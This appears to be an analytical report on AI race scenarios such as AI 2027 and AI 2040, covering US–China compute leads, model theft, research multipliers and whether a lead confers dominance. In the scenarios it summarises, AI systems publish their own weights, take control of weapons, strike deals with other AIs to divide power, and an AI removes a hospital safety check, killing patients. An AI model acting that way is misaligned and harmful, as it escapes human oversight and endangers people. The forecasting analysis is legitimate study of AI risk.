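Close rivals help the Americans in Veld's story. In AI 2027, OpenBrain loses its lead by shutting down Agent-4, but here Elaris already has a strong model that turns out to be mostly aligned. Veld argues that a narrow race produces a wider variety of powerful AIs, which makes it more likely that at least one is aligned, but also that at least one is misaligned. He isn't sure which would win. He says Elaris succeeds partly because he is more optimistic about alignment than the rest of the AI Futures Project.

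The public may also get an earlier warning in a narrow race, because companies need revenue and so release powerful models sooner. In the story, NeuroMorph's AI removes a safety check from a hospital's software and four patients die. The deaths and rising unemployment prepare the public and the government to react strongly when the evidence about Agent-4 leaks.

The usual argument against a narrow lead is that no developer can slow down without falling behind. Veld agrees that this makes a catastrophe more likely, but he gives it little weight in his story because OpenBrain devotes only 3% of its compute to alignment in AI 2027 anyway. OpenBrain's rivals in his story devote two or three times that share. His scenario is therefore more useful for showing ways that close competitors might help than for judging whether they make things safer overall.

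The American lead also affects the final settlement less than one might expect. Agent-4 puts its weights online, and more than a dozen countries start using it because they fear American dominance. Agent-4 gains control of weapons in those countries, while DeepCent's AI gains influence over China's military. The two AIs estimate that they have only a 10% chance of taking over and would probably lose a war. They also know they will soon fall far behind in capability, so they offer Elaris's AI a deal.

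Under the deal, DeepCent's AI gets half of space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and the United States and its allies get the remaining quarter. Elaris's AI accepts less than its side's strength would justify because it wants to avoid war and prefers a certain share to the risk of losing everything. On Earth, the Chinese government eventually falls and a US-led world government takes over. Kokotajlo commented that the sequence felt a bit too fast and too optimistic. He thought the United States might have kept racing and won everything, or a world war might have broken out.

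### Keeping the lead or trading it

In some scenarios, the size of the lead depends on government policy. Anthropic has published two scenarios for US–China competition in 2028. It argues that the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped China from evading export controls on chips and from carrying out distillation attacks, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of a rival's model. The lower figure is twice the gap in AI 2027, where DeepCent trails by six months in mid-2026.

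Anthropic estimates that a policy could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months if governments adopt it soon. It believes such a lead would also help efforts to discuss AI safety with Chinese experts. Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers that the policy would hold back.

AI 2040 proposes a "Plan A" in which the United States gives up its lead in exchange for a deal with China. Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the plan in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). In the scenario, the American government becomes convinced that it can't control AI while the race continues, but it fears that China would overtake it if it slowed down alone, so it proposes joint regulation. China agrees partly because it is also worried about AI, and partly because it is losing the race and would be better off with an enforced tie.

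Both countries then raise the limit on AI capabilities together, at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they stop at AIs that match the most brilliant people and use them for safety research. Around 2040, before superintelligence arrives, the countries become confident that the AIs are aligned and give them the final say over things like nuclear weapons. Elected presidents and party leaders still make everyday policy, but an AI would refuse to launch missiles during a coup.

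Keeping the countries' AIs level would not be enough to prevent an arms race if one economy pulled ahead. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of the American economy growing by 150% a year and China's by 100%. If they start at the same size, the American economy is about nine times the size of China's after ten years. In the scenario, the countries avoid an arms race by confining AI-driven growth to special zones that all of them can monitor.

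The most obvious difficulty is getting both countries to accept a tie when one is ahead. *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, collects several such objections. One critic, Yishan, thinks that China might accept equality but never a deal that preserves American superiority. Another, Prakash, adds that the United States will insist on staying ahead. If both are right, no deal is possible. Mowshowitz agrees that this is hard, but notes that many agreements looked impossible until there was enough pressure to make them. A large American lead makes the problem worse, because it gives China more reason to want a tie and the United States less.

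### Why a covert project would fall behind

A country could also sign the deal and secretly continue developing AI. AI 2040 assumes that China will cheat if it would benefit from cheating, so it has to explain why a hidden project wouldn't soon have the lead.

Their first reason is that the project would have very few chips. Astral Codex Ten describes how the two governments would find the rest. Only a few companies design AI chips and only a few factories make them, so inspectors can follow each new chip from the factory. Most existing chips are in enormous data centres that are hard to hide, and many of the others can be traced through sales records. The team estimates that the governments would find 98.5% of existing chips this way and move them to sites that both can monitor. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Kokotajlo similarly says that about 99% of AI-relevant compute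 is in large data centres that countries could declare.

In the branch where China does cheat, its hidden project has computing power equal to about 500,000 H100 chips. The world has the equivalent of about 200 million at the start of 2029, and about half of that goes to AI research, so the hidden project has about 1/200 as much compute as legal AI research. A member of the AI 2040 team says in a comment under *Introduction For and Reactions To Plan A* that, even with good preparation, the project would have about 30 times less compute than the leading companies had before the deal.

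Better algorithms could make up for missing chips. If algorithms became three times as efficient every year and the hidden project could copy every improvement, it would make up for a thirtyfold chip shortage in about three years. The authors therefore want the deal to slow algorithmic progress and legal projects to advance mainly by adding chips, which a hidden project can't copy.

The hidden project would also struggle to get help from the best AIs. Legal data centres monitor what people use their AIs for, so the project couldn't easily use those AIs for its research. It would have to rely on weaker AIs of its own, which would lower its AI R&D progress multiplier. It would also lack the stolen model and the large share of China's chips that kept DeepCent close to OpenBrain in AI 2027.

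With these limits, the team calculates that a hidden project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve themselves faster and faster. It gives such a project about a 10% chance of building an AI better than the top human experts by 2040 without being detected. The team also expects lie detectors and better monitoring to rule out hidden projects by then. The plan therefore needs to hold China back only for a limited period. Alexander cites the danger of hidden chips as one reason not to delay much longer than a decade or two.

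The strongest objection is that all of this depends on compute staying essential. One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement argued that researchers will probably discover an algorithm so efficient that modest hardware is enough for a superhuman AI. If they published it, the hidden 1.5% of chips would no longer be a small problem, so the reader would restrict what researchers can share. Kokotajlo replied that he was open to this if there were enough political support, but that such limits would make it harder for the public to judge the risks.

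In reply to a similar worry, the team says that sudden breakthroughs that work with far less compute than the leading projects use have been rare. People have long tried and failed to copy the brain's efficiency. This is reasonable evidence about the past, but Plan A would have millions of expert-level AIs, some of which could look for such an algorithm. The deal would have to stop them from finding it or stop it from spreading.

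Another reader, commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog, thinks that China would gain from cheating even if its hidden project failed, because the deal would slow the United States down anyway. The reader concludes that cheating is much more likely than 10%. But the team's 10% is the chance that a covert project succeeds, so a stronger motive for trying doesn't change it directly. The motive could still matter if it led China to prepare earlier or hide more chips than the model assumes. *Additional Research for Plan A* says that team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain quite uncertain.

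The race could also restart if the deal collapses, which the team considers much more likely than a successful covert project. The researcher Tom Davidson calls the compute built under the deal "dry tinder", according to the suggestions for further work on *Plan A*. If the rules broke down, the countries could quickly switch all those chips to making AIs more capable, and a small lead might then grow very fast.

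The interview behind *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* includes a proposal to make new chips easy to destroy under a deal between the United States and China. Each country would hold a kill switch for the other's new chips, or both would build data centres abroad, where an attack would be less likely to start a world war. For example, the United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada. Neither country would then gain from leaving the deal with more compute.

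This protects the balance in chips but not America's earlier lead in research, since the deal makes research public. One reader worries that if the deal collapsed, dozens of projects would be able to build superintelligence, compared with only a few before the deal. On this view, Plan A would give up the American lead in exchange for several years of safety research, and the United States couldn't regain it if the deal failed.

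### Do slower takeoffs leave more competitors?

A slow takeoff should plausibly leave more projects with some power at the end, because a project three months behind the leader would not be far behind in capability and would have time to copy the leader before the gap became decisive.

The scenarios don't follow the pattern of fast takeoffs producing one dominant AI and slow ones producing several. AI 2027 and Veld's scenario both have fast takeoffs, yet every ending includes a bargain between at least two AIs. Dean's fast branch ends with one AI in charge, but so does his slow branch, where China's AI deliberately stops the United States from building its own. AI 2040 has the longest delay, and many companies and countries stay involved, but that is because a treaty limits them all. Most of these scenarios also come from the same small group, so even a clear pattern would be weak evidence.

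Dean's slow branch suggests one reason extra time might not prevent one competitor from dominating. At first, as expected, several companies in both countries invent online learning within a few months of each other. After AIs take over the research, progress speeds up and a four-month gap becomes enormous. A takeoff can be slow overall and still have a very fast final stage. For several competitors to survive, progress would have to stay slow through that stage, or something would have to stop the leader from using its advantage.

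In Veld's story, the threat of war gives the weaker side bargaining power. Agent-4 and DeepCent's AI are about to fall far behind, but they can still cause enough deaths to make a deal attractive. In Dean's slow branch, China's air defences remove the American nuclear threat, so China has no need to bargain. The endings differ mainly because the weaker side can still do serious damage in Veld's story but not in Dean's.

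Dean argues that the speed of takeoff is linked to which country wins, but not that a slow takeoff leaves more competitors, and in his own story it doesn't. Veld assumes close competition at the start and a fast takeoff, so his scenario can't show what a slower takeoff would do. In AI 2040, the deal causes both the slow progress and the balance between countries.

Özcan and colleagues make their assumptions more explicit. One of their methods is morphological analysis, in which people list the main uncertainties, give each a few possible values and combine values that seem to fit together. If a scenario built this way combines slow progress with many competitors, the authors judged that combination plausible. They may be right, but the scenario is not evidence that they are.

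## How AI 2027's lead figures were derived

The leads in AI 2027 are also based on assumptions, but its authors gave reasons for many of them in footnotes and in supplements on compute, security and takeoff. They calculated some of the numbers, took others from small surveys and chose the rest by judgement.

| Figure in the story | Basis | Type of estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Other companies 3–9 months behind | No measurement given | Judgement |
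| DeepCent 6 months behind in mid-2026 | DeepSeek's R1 against OpenAI's o1 | Judgement from one comparison |
| China with 12% of AI compute | Chip counts and spending | Model with estimated inputs |
| OpenBrain with 20% of AI compute | Projected spending by AI companies | Model that assumes growing concentration |
| One theft of a model, in February 2027 | Security levels and workshop polls | Judgement |
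| OpenBrain's multipliers | Small surveys and guessed speedups | Model with mostly judged inputs |
| DeepCent's multiplier of 10 and 2-month lag | Its shortage of compute after the theft | Judgement |

AI 2027 also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises. An exercise can show how someone playing the President reacts to the news that China is two months behind, but not how many chips China has or how much an AI speeds up research. The exercises therefore probably influenced what people in the story do about the lead more than how long the lead is.

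### One comparison behind the six months

The estimate that OpenBrain's competitors trail it by three to nine months has the least support. The AI Futures Project writes only that it imagines them to be that far behind.

The compute projections allow a rough check, though the calculation is this report's own. The AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast* assumes for illustration that OpenAI becomes the leader and has 20% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2027. Google's AGI work has 16%, xAI 12%, Anthropic 11% and Meta's AGI work 6%. The leader's compute grows 3.4-fold a year, so OpenAI would have reached Google's end-of-2027 level about two months earlier. By the same measure, xAI would be five months behind, Anthropic six and Meta twelve. This is close to the story's range, but it covers only compute, and for a date two years after the range first appears.

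The six-month figure for DeepCent is based on the gap between two real models, OpenAI's o1 and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek. OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, and DeepSeek released R1, which the AI Futures Project considered competitive with o1, in January 2025. The project thought the true gap was wider than the one month between releases, because OpenAI had probably been working on o1 for many months and had a version about as good as R1 a few months before launching o1.

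R1 was about four months behind if "a few" means three, and six if it means five, so six months is only one of the gaps consistent with the footnote. The footnote also doesn't make the same correction for DeepSeek. If DeepSeek had R1 running for some time before releasing it, the gap was smaller. The story then uses the figure for mid-2026, a year and a half after the two releases, which assumes that the lag stayed about the same.

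Dean's *Security Forecast* (2025) also puts China about six months behind until early 2027. Dean uses this lag to work out when each side would tighten its security, so his supplement doesn't independently confirm the figure.

### Counting China's chips

The compute figures are based on much more evidence. The AI Futures Project forecast how many chips the world will make and who will have them, and it describes these forecasts as uncertain but informed and relatively independent of the story. But it describes its breakdown of how a leading company would use its compute as a best guess.

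The forecast measures compute in H100-equivalents, which express each chip's processing speed as a multiple of that of Nvidia's H100. It projects that the average new chip will become 1.35 times as efficient each year and that chip production, limited mainly by advanced packaging and fast memory, will grow 1.65-fold a year. Together, these increases would make the world's stock of AI compute grow about 2.25-fold a year.

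The AI Futures Project estimated that China used 14% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2024. ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu owned about 9%. The project added half of the 9% it assigned to the rest of the world, because much of that was in Malaysia and Singapore, where Chinese companies probably rented it or smuggled the chips into China. It expects China to use about 13% of the world's AI compute by the end of 2027 and to devote 90% of that to building AGI, which gives the Chinese AGI effort about 12% of the world total.

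For the year to mid-2026, a footnote in the story breaks the figure down by type of chip. China goes from 1.5 million H100-equivalents to 3 million:

- 60,000 smuggled Nvidia GB300s add 450,000.
- Two million Huawei 910Cs add 800,000.
- About a million weaker chips that China buys legally add 250,000.

In the forecast, the world total grows from 18 million to 40 million that year, so at that point, halfway through, it should be about 27 million. China's 3 million would then be 11% of the total, close to the stated 12%.

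China's share of world compute may not have fallen by August 2027, although the story gives a figure of 10% for that month. DeepCent's main site has 5 million H100-equivalents by then, or 60% of the national total, so China has about 8.3 million. That is still about 12% of a world total of roughly 70 million. DeepCent uses another 15% of China's compute elsewhere, which brings its share of the world total to about 9%. The 10% therefore fits DeepCent better than China as a whole.

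Later estimates support AI 2027's total for China's compute. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents through 2025, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is roughly a third of China's compute, which implies a total of about 2 million. AI 2027's figures for mid-2025 and mid-2026 imply 2.1 million at the end of 2025. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, gives 2.8 million, with a 90% confidence range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. It also counts chips that Chinese users access through the cloud in other countries, so it isn't directly comparable with AI 2027's 3 million chips inside China.

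OpenBrain's 20% share depends more on a prediction about the industry. OpenAI used about 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2024. The AI Futures Project expects that share to quadruple, because Microsoft and other investors keep building compute for OpenAI while smaller buyers get crowded out. If compute stayed more dispersed, a centralised Chinese project with 10% could match or pass the American leader.

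In AI 2027, DeepCent has half of OpenBrain's compute in August 2027. At a growth rate of 3.4-fold a year, OpenBrain had that amount about seven months earlier, so DeepCent would be about seven months behind if compute alone determined capability. AI 2027 puts the lag at two months and attributes the difference to a stolen model and stolen ideas.

### The theft that resets the lag

Dean adapts five security levels from RAND, an American research organisation. A company at level three can protect its weights, with 95% probability, from attackers such as a crime syndicate with a budget of up to $1 million and a team of about ten. A company at level five can stop a top-priority operation by one of the most capable states, with a budget of up to $1 billion and about a thousand people. Dean expects American companies to reach level three in 2026 and level five about a year later, with a lot of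 government help. China can therefore attack in early 2027 with far more resources than OpenBrain can withstand.

He also polled security professionals at AI security workshops, who largely agreed that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030. This makes a theft plausible but doesn't support February 2027 over any other month. The date matters because DeepCent's lag falls to almost zero when it gets the model. If the theft had happened in May, DeepCent would have started from a better model and had only three months to fall behind again by August.

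AI 2027 has China steal only Agent-2, although its authors thought it very plausible that China would take Agent-3 or Agent-4 as well. They settled on a single theft partly because OpenBrain could quickly make another one slower and harder. After losing Agent-2, OpenBrain closes many of its data centres' fast internet connections, so copying out Agent-3's roughly 10 terabytes would take over three months. DeepCent is only two months behind, so it would gain little from a model that was at least three months old by the time China had all of it.

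Stolen ideas take up much less data than stolen weights. Dean counts a theft as successful if the attacker gets a tenth of the most important 10 kilobytes of a company's recent research, or about one long paragraph of text. He assumes that about 0.5% of the leading American company's roughly 1,000 researchers were passing on secrets in 2024, which he compares to the rate of spying in the Manhattan Project. He expects this to rise to 1% in 2026, or about 20 of the roughly 2,000 employees with access.

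RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) supports the idea that algorithmic secrets are hard to keep. Unlike weights, they are spread across code, documents, messages and people's memories, and a person can reveal some of them in a brief conversation. RAND lists 44 ways to obtain them. If Dean is too optimistic about OpenBrain stopping these leaks by the end of 2027, DeepCent's lag should be smaller than in the story.

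Sabotage could lengthen or shorten the lag. AI 2027 tentatively assumes that the two sides' attacks on each other would roughly cancel out.

### Where the multipliers come from

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, assume that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, and then estimate how much it and its successors would speed up research if training compute stayed fixed. They multiply several guesses for the superhuman coder:

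- A company could concentrate its compute on its most important project, which might speed up research 1.5 to 3 times.
- Smaller experiments would add a factor of 1.2 to 2, and so would catching bugs before they waste compute.
- More elaborate experiments would add a factor of 1.1 to 1.5.
- Identical AIs might share the same blind spots, which would multiply the speed by 0.8 to 1.

The result is 5.8, which AI 2027 rounds down to 5 and describes as just a guess. In the story, OpenBrain's multiplier in March is 4.

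OpenBrain reaches the next stage, a superhuman AI researcher, by August. The same method gives 417 for this stage, but Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that was too high and relied on two other methods.

The first of these starts from every researcher working 30 times faster with the same amount of compute. In a poll of six AI safety researchers, the median answer was that having a tenth of the compute would slow their research to 60% of its current speed. AI 2027 lowers this to 40% for researchers at the leading companies, who use more compute, and extrapolates to 22% for a thirtieth of the compute. Thirty times 22% is about 7. AI 2027 multiplies this by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making all of them as good as the best, then reduces the product because the AIs would be too alike. The result is 26, with a 90% range of 8 to 139.

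The second method uses a survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They were asked to imagine 30 copies of each colleague working 30 times as fast, and on average expected AI progress to speed up about fivefold. Kokotajlo and Lifland doubled this to get the speedup in algorithms alone, then multiplied by the same 2.5 for quality and got 24.

The forecasters were surprised that the two methods agreed so closely, and settled on 25. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both methods use the factor of 2.5. The forecasters got that factor by asking eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster their company would be if everyone were as good as its best researcher. If these eight were wrong, both results would be wrong by the same proportion.

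OpenBrain's multiplier of 10 in June falls between the two stages. In the model, the multiplier grows exponentially from 5 at the first stage to 25 at the second, so it is about 11 at the midpoint. Four professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch expected a slower rise. Their combined estimate was 0.55 years between the two stages, compared with 0.3 in AI 2027's simulation.

In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a note that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement. That month, the AI Futures Project replaced the forecast with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which predicts less of a speedup before AI fully automates coding. In 2026, the AI Futures Project also took into account that a company has to train a model before benefiting from better algorithms, which makes very fast takeoffs less likely.

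### How a lag grows or shrinks

AI 2027 gives DeepCent's lag and both sides' multipliers, so readers can check whether the figures are consistent. The calculation below is not in AI 2027.

Suppose that DeepCent is now where OpenBrain was τ months ago. Over the next month, DeepCent covers some of the same ground that OpenBrain covered τ months earlier. If it moves as fast as OpenBrain did then, the lag stays the same. If it moves half as fast, it covers only half a month of OpenBrain's past progress, and the lag grows by half a month. In general:

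rate of change of τ = 1 − (DeepCent's speed now ÷ OpenBrain's speed τ months ago)

The formula doesn't include current speed for OpenBrain, so OpenBrain's August multiplier of 25 doesn't affect the lag. DeepCent's multiplier in August is 10, the same as OpenBrain's in June, so the lag stays at two months.

This calculation assumes that DeepCent then stays at a multiplier of 10 and that each of OpenBrain's multipliers holds until the story gives the next one. In September, DeepCent makes the progress OpenBrain made in July, at the same speed, so the lag is still two months. In October, it starts on the progress OpenBrain made in August at a multiplier of 25. The lag then grows by 1 − 10/25, or 0.6 months a month. The lag is 2.6 months at the start of November and 3.2 at the end, which matches the three months in the race ending.

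But this method measures the lead by counting back to when OpenBrain was at DeepCent's level. If DeepCent stayed at 10, it would still need at least five months to reach OpenBrain's October level. The two methods give the same lead only if DeepCent speeds up as OpenBrain did.

The two-month lead in August is also close to what the supplements' inputs would give. After the theft, DeepCent needs about a month to get Agent-2 running well on its mixture of chips, many of them slower and harder to connect, which leaves five months until August. If a tenth of the compute reduces research speed to 40%, as Kokotajlo and Lifland assume, half the compute should reduce it to about 76%. At that speed, DeepCent would cover 3.8 months of OpenBrain's progress in the five months and, counting the month spent on setup, end up 2.2 months behind.

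If DeepCent kept accelerating this way, its lag would grow by about a quarter of a month each month and reach 2.9 months by November. The lag is therefore about three months whether DeepCent stays at 10 or speeds up with half as much compute.

This makes the two- and three-month lags reasonable given a theft in February, but it doesn't make the theft more likely. Because the theft eliminates the earlier lag, the comparison between R1 and o1 has almost no effect on these later figures. If that comparison had given a lag of four months or eight, DeepCent would still have started again from Agent-2 and been about two months behind in August.

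### Six months can be a smaller lead than two

In mid-2026, OpenBrain's multiplier is about 1.5, so its six-month lead equals nine months of ordinary research. By August 2027 its lead is two months, which equals 35 months of ordinary research at a multiplier of 17.5, the average of its June and August figures. The lead has fallen by two thirds in calendar time but almost quadrupled in ordinary research time.

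Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that human researchers would most likely need about four years to get from a superhuman coder to a superhuman AI researcher, if the coder weren't already one. DeepCent is therefore behind by roughly three quarters of that step in capability.

Compute, the other half of AI progress, doesn't speed up, so the mid-2026 lead is worth only 7.5 months of overall progress and the August 2027 lead about 18.5 months. This makes the second lead 2.5 times as large as the first, instead of almost four times.

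These conversions are much less certain than the lags because they depend on the size of the multiplier. The lag formula uses only the ratio between the two projects' speeds, so overestimating both multipliers by a factor of two wouldn't change the lag, but it would double the lead in ordinary research time. Across the 90% range for a superhuman AI researcher's multiplier, two months could be worth anywhere from 16 months to 23 years of ordinary research.

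### Why the group expects an American lead

Many readers thought AI 2027 underestimated China. The AI Futures Project responded later in 2025 with *Why America Wins*, which puts China three to six months behind through 2028. That range loosely summarizes the scenario, in which DeepCent is only two months behind for much of 2027 and catches up in the slowdown ending.

The argument is mainly about compute. The AI Futures Project estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75% of the world's advanced AI chips and China about 15%, and it expects these shares to stay about the same through 2027. Chinese companies spend about a quarter as much on AI chips as American ones, and export controls make their compute about 60% more expensive. American companies therefore add 6.4 times as much compute each year as Chinese ones, slightly more than their existing five-to-one advantage.

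America's fivefold advantage in chips translates into a lead of only three to six months because many companies share those chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that Google has about 15% of the world's compute, OpenAI 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. If China puts two thirds of its chips into one project, that project has 10% of the world total, while the leading American project has 15–20%, or 1.5 to 2 times as much.

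The AI Futures Project considers its assumptions generous to China. It assumes that the United States continues to enforce its export controls poorly and hardly centralises its compute, while China centralises almost all of its compute within about a year. With better enforcement, the project expects a strong American lead that lasts beyond 2035. Without better enforcement, it expects a slight lead in 2027 and almost none by 2030.

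Some readers pointed out that China also has more engineers and more electricity. Electricity is unlikely to matter much by 2028, because a country only needs enough to run the chips it has. The engineers are a more serious objection, because they can develop better algorithms, which can make up for a shortage of chips.

The AI Futures Project doubts that China has better researchers, because the United States attracts talent worldwide. It also argues that good ideas don't stay secret for long, because companies read each other's papers, study each other's models and hire each other's staff. The group found DeepSeek's R1 impressive, but it cites a later estimate that DeepSeek had spent about $1.6 billion, not the $6 million in early reports, and it thinks that American models released around the same time performed better for their price.

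The AI Futures Project thinks it would barely matter if China had two to four times as much talent. In its takeoff model, AIs increase the amount of talent a thousandfold but speed up research only 25-fold, because there isn't enough compute to test all the new ideas.

This seems too dismissive for the years before AIs do most of the research. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that 30 times as many workers would triple the speed of research. If each doubling of the workforce speeds up research by the same factor, twice as many researchers would work about 1.25 times as fast, and four times as many about 1.6 times as fast. The extra researchers could make up for having half the compute, which would slow research to 76% of its speed. China would still have less compute for training, but its advantage in talent could help it stay close until AIs did the research, when that advantage would mostly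 disappear.

### Did the forecast neglect Huawei?

Another objection was that the compute supplement hardly discusses Chinese chip production. Its model of global chipmaking capacity focuses on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix, and the supplement mentions Chinese chips mainly when it divides up the total.

The objection became more pressing a week after AI 2027 came out, when Huawei announced CloudMatrix 384. This system connects 384 Huawei chips so closely that they work almost like one very large chip, which helps train and run large reasoning models quickly. China had lacked a system like this. If China could also make enough chips for many such systems, the American advantage might shrink faster than AI 2027 assumes.

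The AI Futures Project replied in *Why America Wins* that Huawei's system is less efficient than Nvidia's. Huawei needs about twice as much silicon and memory to match Nvidia's best system, which may roughly double the manufacturing cost. Huawei was still using silicon from TSMC and memory from Samsung, and the cost could rise further if it had to switch to Chinese suppliers. Chinese companies also spend much less on chips, so the group still expected the compute gap to stay about the same size.

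In AI 2027, Huawei's chips provide 800,000 of the 1.5 million H100-equivalents that China adds in the year to mid-2026, more than any other source. This may be an overestimate. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cites a reported Huawei target of 400,000 910B and 910C chips for 2025, a fifth of the two million 910Cs that AI 2027 expects in a year. It adds that these chips often have defects and are shared among many developers, which makes them harder to use for one large training run.

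The best evidence for the objection is *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. It estimates that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC could make tens of millions of processor dies a year for Huawei if it used all its advanced capacity for them. SMIC wouldn't do that, since other customers need chips too, but it could probably meet a large part of Chinese demand with much less of that capacity.

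But AI chips need fast memory as well as processor dies. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an estimate from September 2026 that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory, that share could fall to around 1% by 2028. The objection is a fair criticism of the supplement, which should have explained China's production in more detail, but a fuller account would probably not have shortened DeepCent's lag in 2027.

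## How large a lead the authors think is enough for dominance

Historically, a country whose weapons were two months ahead of its neighbours' would usually have gained almost nothing from the lead. The claim that a lead of months could decide who controls AI therefore depends on rapid progress, because a lead of the same length gives a larger technological advantage when technology improves faster. Kokotajlo published an argument of this kind in 2019, and AI 2027 includes a version of it.

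### The 30-year comparison

In 2019, Kokotajlo saw a chance of 30% or more that a single project or AI would be able to gain a decisive strategic advantage, even if AI development was something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He accepted that forecast for the sake of argument. It came from the AI researcher Paul Christiano, whom many of Kokotajlo's opponents cited. They expected many projects to improve together and copy one another. They thought no project could get far ahead, because it would have to innovate faster than the rest of the world combined, and that if one did, the others would form a coalition against it.

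Kokotajlo began with wars between countries. To compare their strength, he borrowed chess players' Elo ratings, in which a player who is 400 points ahead wins about 90% of the time. He estimated that Germany in 1939 was about 400 points stronger than both Poland and the entire world of 1910. If all of Germany had travelled back 29 years, it would probably have won a war against everyone. He claimed that on several occasions in the past 300 years, one country could have taken over the world of 30 years earlier.

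Most of his evidence came from weapons. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and soon became obsolete themselves. He used "obsolete" to mean roughly that one new ship could defeat all the old ones together. An air squadron from 30 years in the future could shoot down enemy planes until it ran out of ammunition. He also pointed out that a few technologically advanced countries had divided up most of the world, and were limited mainly by their rivalry with each other.

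If a 30-year lead was enough during the Industrial Revolution, a shorter one should be enough when progress is faster:

lead needed = 30 years ÷ speedup

The leader would need three years at 10 times the speed and 0.3 years, or a little under four months, at 100 times.

This assumes that only the size of the technological gap between the two sides matters. But Germany in 1939 had already built thousands of better tanks and aircraft and had the crews to operate them. A project that gets 30 years ahead in four months may have much better designs than its rivals but no time to build anything.

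Readers also questioned the historical cases. One argued that Germany's tanks would have run out of fuel in 1910, because the world didn't yet produce enough of it. Kokotajlo replied that Germany could have conquered western Europe first, or reorganised its economy in a year or two and then conquered the world. The same reader brought up Afghanistan, where the United States had a technological lead of decades but still failed politically. Kokotajlo accepted this example but wasn't sure what it implied about AI. It at least suggests that a lead large enough to win battles may not be enough to control a country afterwards.

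Another objection was that the 30-year figure applied to large countries. An AI project that spends a billion dollars a year has about 1/100,000 of the world's income, so it would need a much longer lead. Kokotajlo answered with the example of Hernán Cortés, who arrived in Mexico with less than 1/100,000 of the region's income and population and ruled it three years later. Kokotajlo warned that he was not a historian and should check his numbers. Cortés also had tens of thousands of local allies, and a smallpox epidemic weakened his enemies, so his technological lead explains only part of his success.

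### Can a leader stay that far ahead?

Kokotajlo didn't think the leader would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined. If the rest of the world publishes 90 discoveries while the leader makes 10 and keeps them secret, the leader can use 100 and everyone else only 90.

A lead is enough for dominance only if the leader can keep its secrets and afford not to sell them. Kokotajlo expected spying and leaks to increase only a little, even if research became 10 to 100 times faster, because the people and institutions involved would be much the same. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still took four more years to build a bomb. He also expected investors to be patient, since DeepMind was still funded despite losing about a billion dollars a year and never having made a profit. England tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology to itself, but Kokotajlo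 thought a whole economy leaks much more than one AI project does.

Christiano disagreed about funding, arguing that a company that refuses to sell its technology will fall behind those that sell theirs and spend the income on more research. In an economy growing very fast, he argued, even rich investors might soon be unable to keep up. Kokotajlo found this fairly convincing, though he suggested that a government could tax the growing economy to pay for a secret project. Another reader pointed out that companies can sell access to a technology without revealing how it works, as Google does with its search engine. In AI 2027, OpenBrain similarly sells a smaller version of Agent-3 and keeps the full model in-house.

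Kokotajlo also doubted that a coalition would stop the leader. He thought AI research depends heavily on a few talented people talking face to face, which makes sharing it harder than ordinary trade. If a coalition did succeed, it would in effect be a single project and could gain a decisive strategic advantage itself. This is a good reason to expect that someone could dominate, but it weakens the case that the initial leader would.

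He then sketched how a gradual takeoff might go. The leading project starts a year ahead, which he considered normal for technology projects, but spying, leaks and sales reduce its lead to six months. He wrote that by then, six months is equivalent to 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. That requires progress to be 30 to 300 times faster, but he started with a range of 10 to 100 times, which makes six months equivalent to only 5 to 50 years. A six-month lead reaches the 30-year threshold at a speedup of 60.

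In 2021, Kokotajlo withdrew the claim that a leader had a reasonable chance of keeping such a lead for several years. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he attributed the mistake to confusing leads in ideas with leads in time. Suppose a project is one year ahead and the whole field becomes 30 times faster. If every project keeps all its ideas secret, that lead becomes worth 30 years of progress at the old pace. But if most ideas are public and the leader's stock of secrets stays the same size, the lead shrinks to 12 days. That is still worth only one year of progress at the old pace, so the leader is no closer to the threshold than before the speedup.

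Kokotajlo concluded that keeping a three-year lead through a gradual takeoff would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one during the 20th century. The leader could still benefit from attracting the best researchers, collecting more data from users and lobbying for rules that slow its competitors, but he thought these advantages would have to be very strong to preserve the lead.

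He still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough for dominance, and that leads of this length were fairly common. When a reader asked whether the ability to take over should depend on the lead in ideas instead, he said it might, and that his range was a guess.

The correction weakens AI 2027 less than it weakens the 2019 argument. Kokotajlo guessed in his review that doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for one company to become dominant. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's AIs do most of its research, and the company guards the results. Its race with DeepCent is therefore closer to the case where everyone keeps their ideas secret and the lead in time stays the same.

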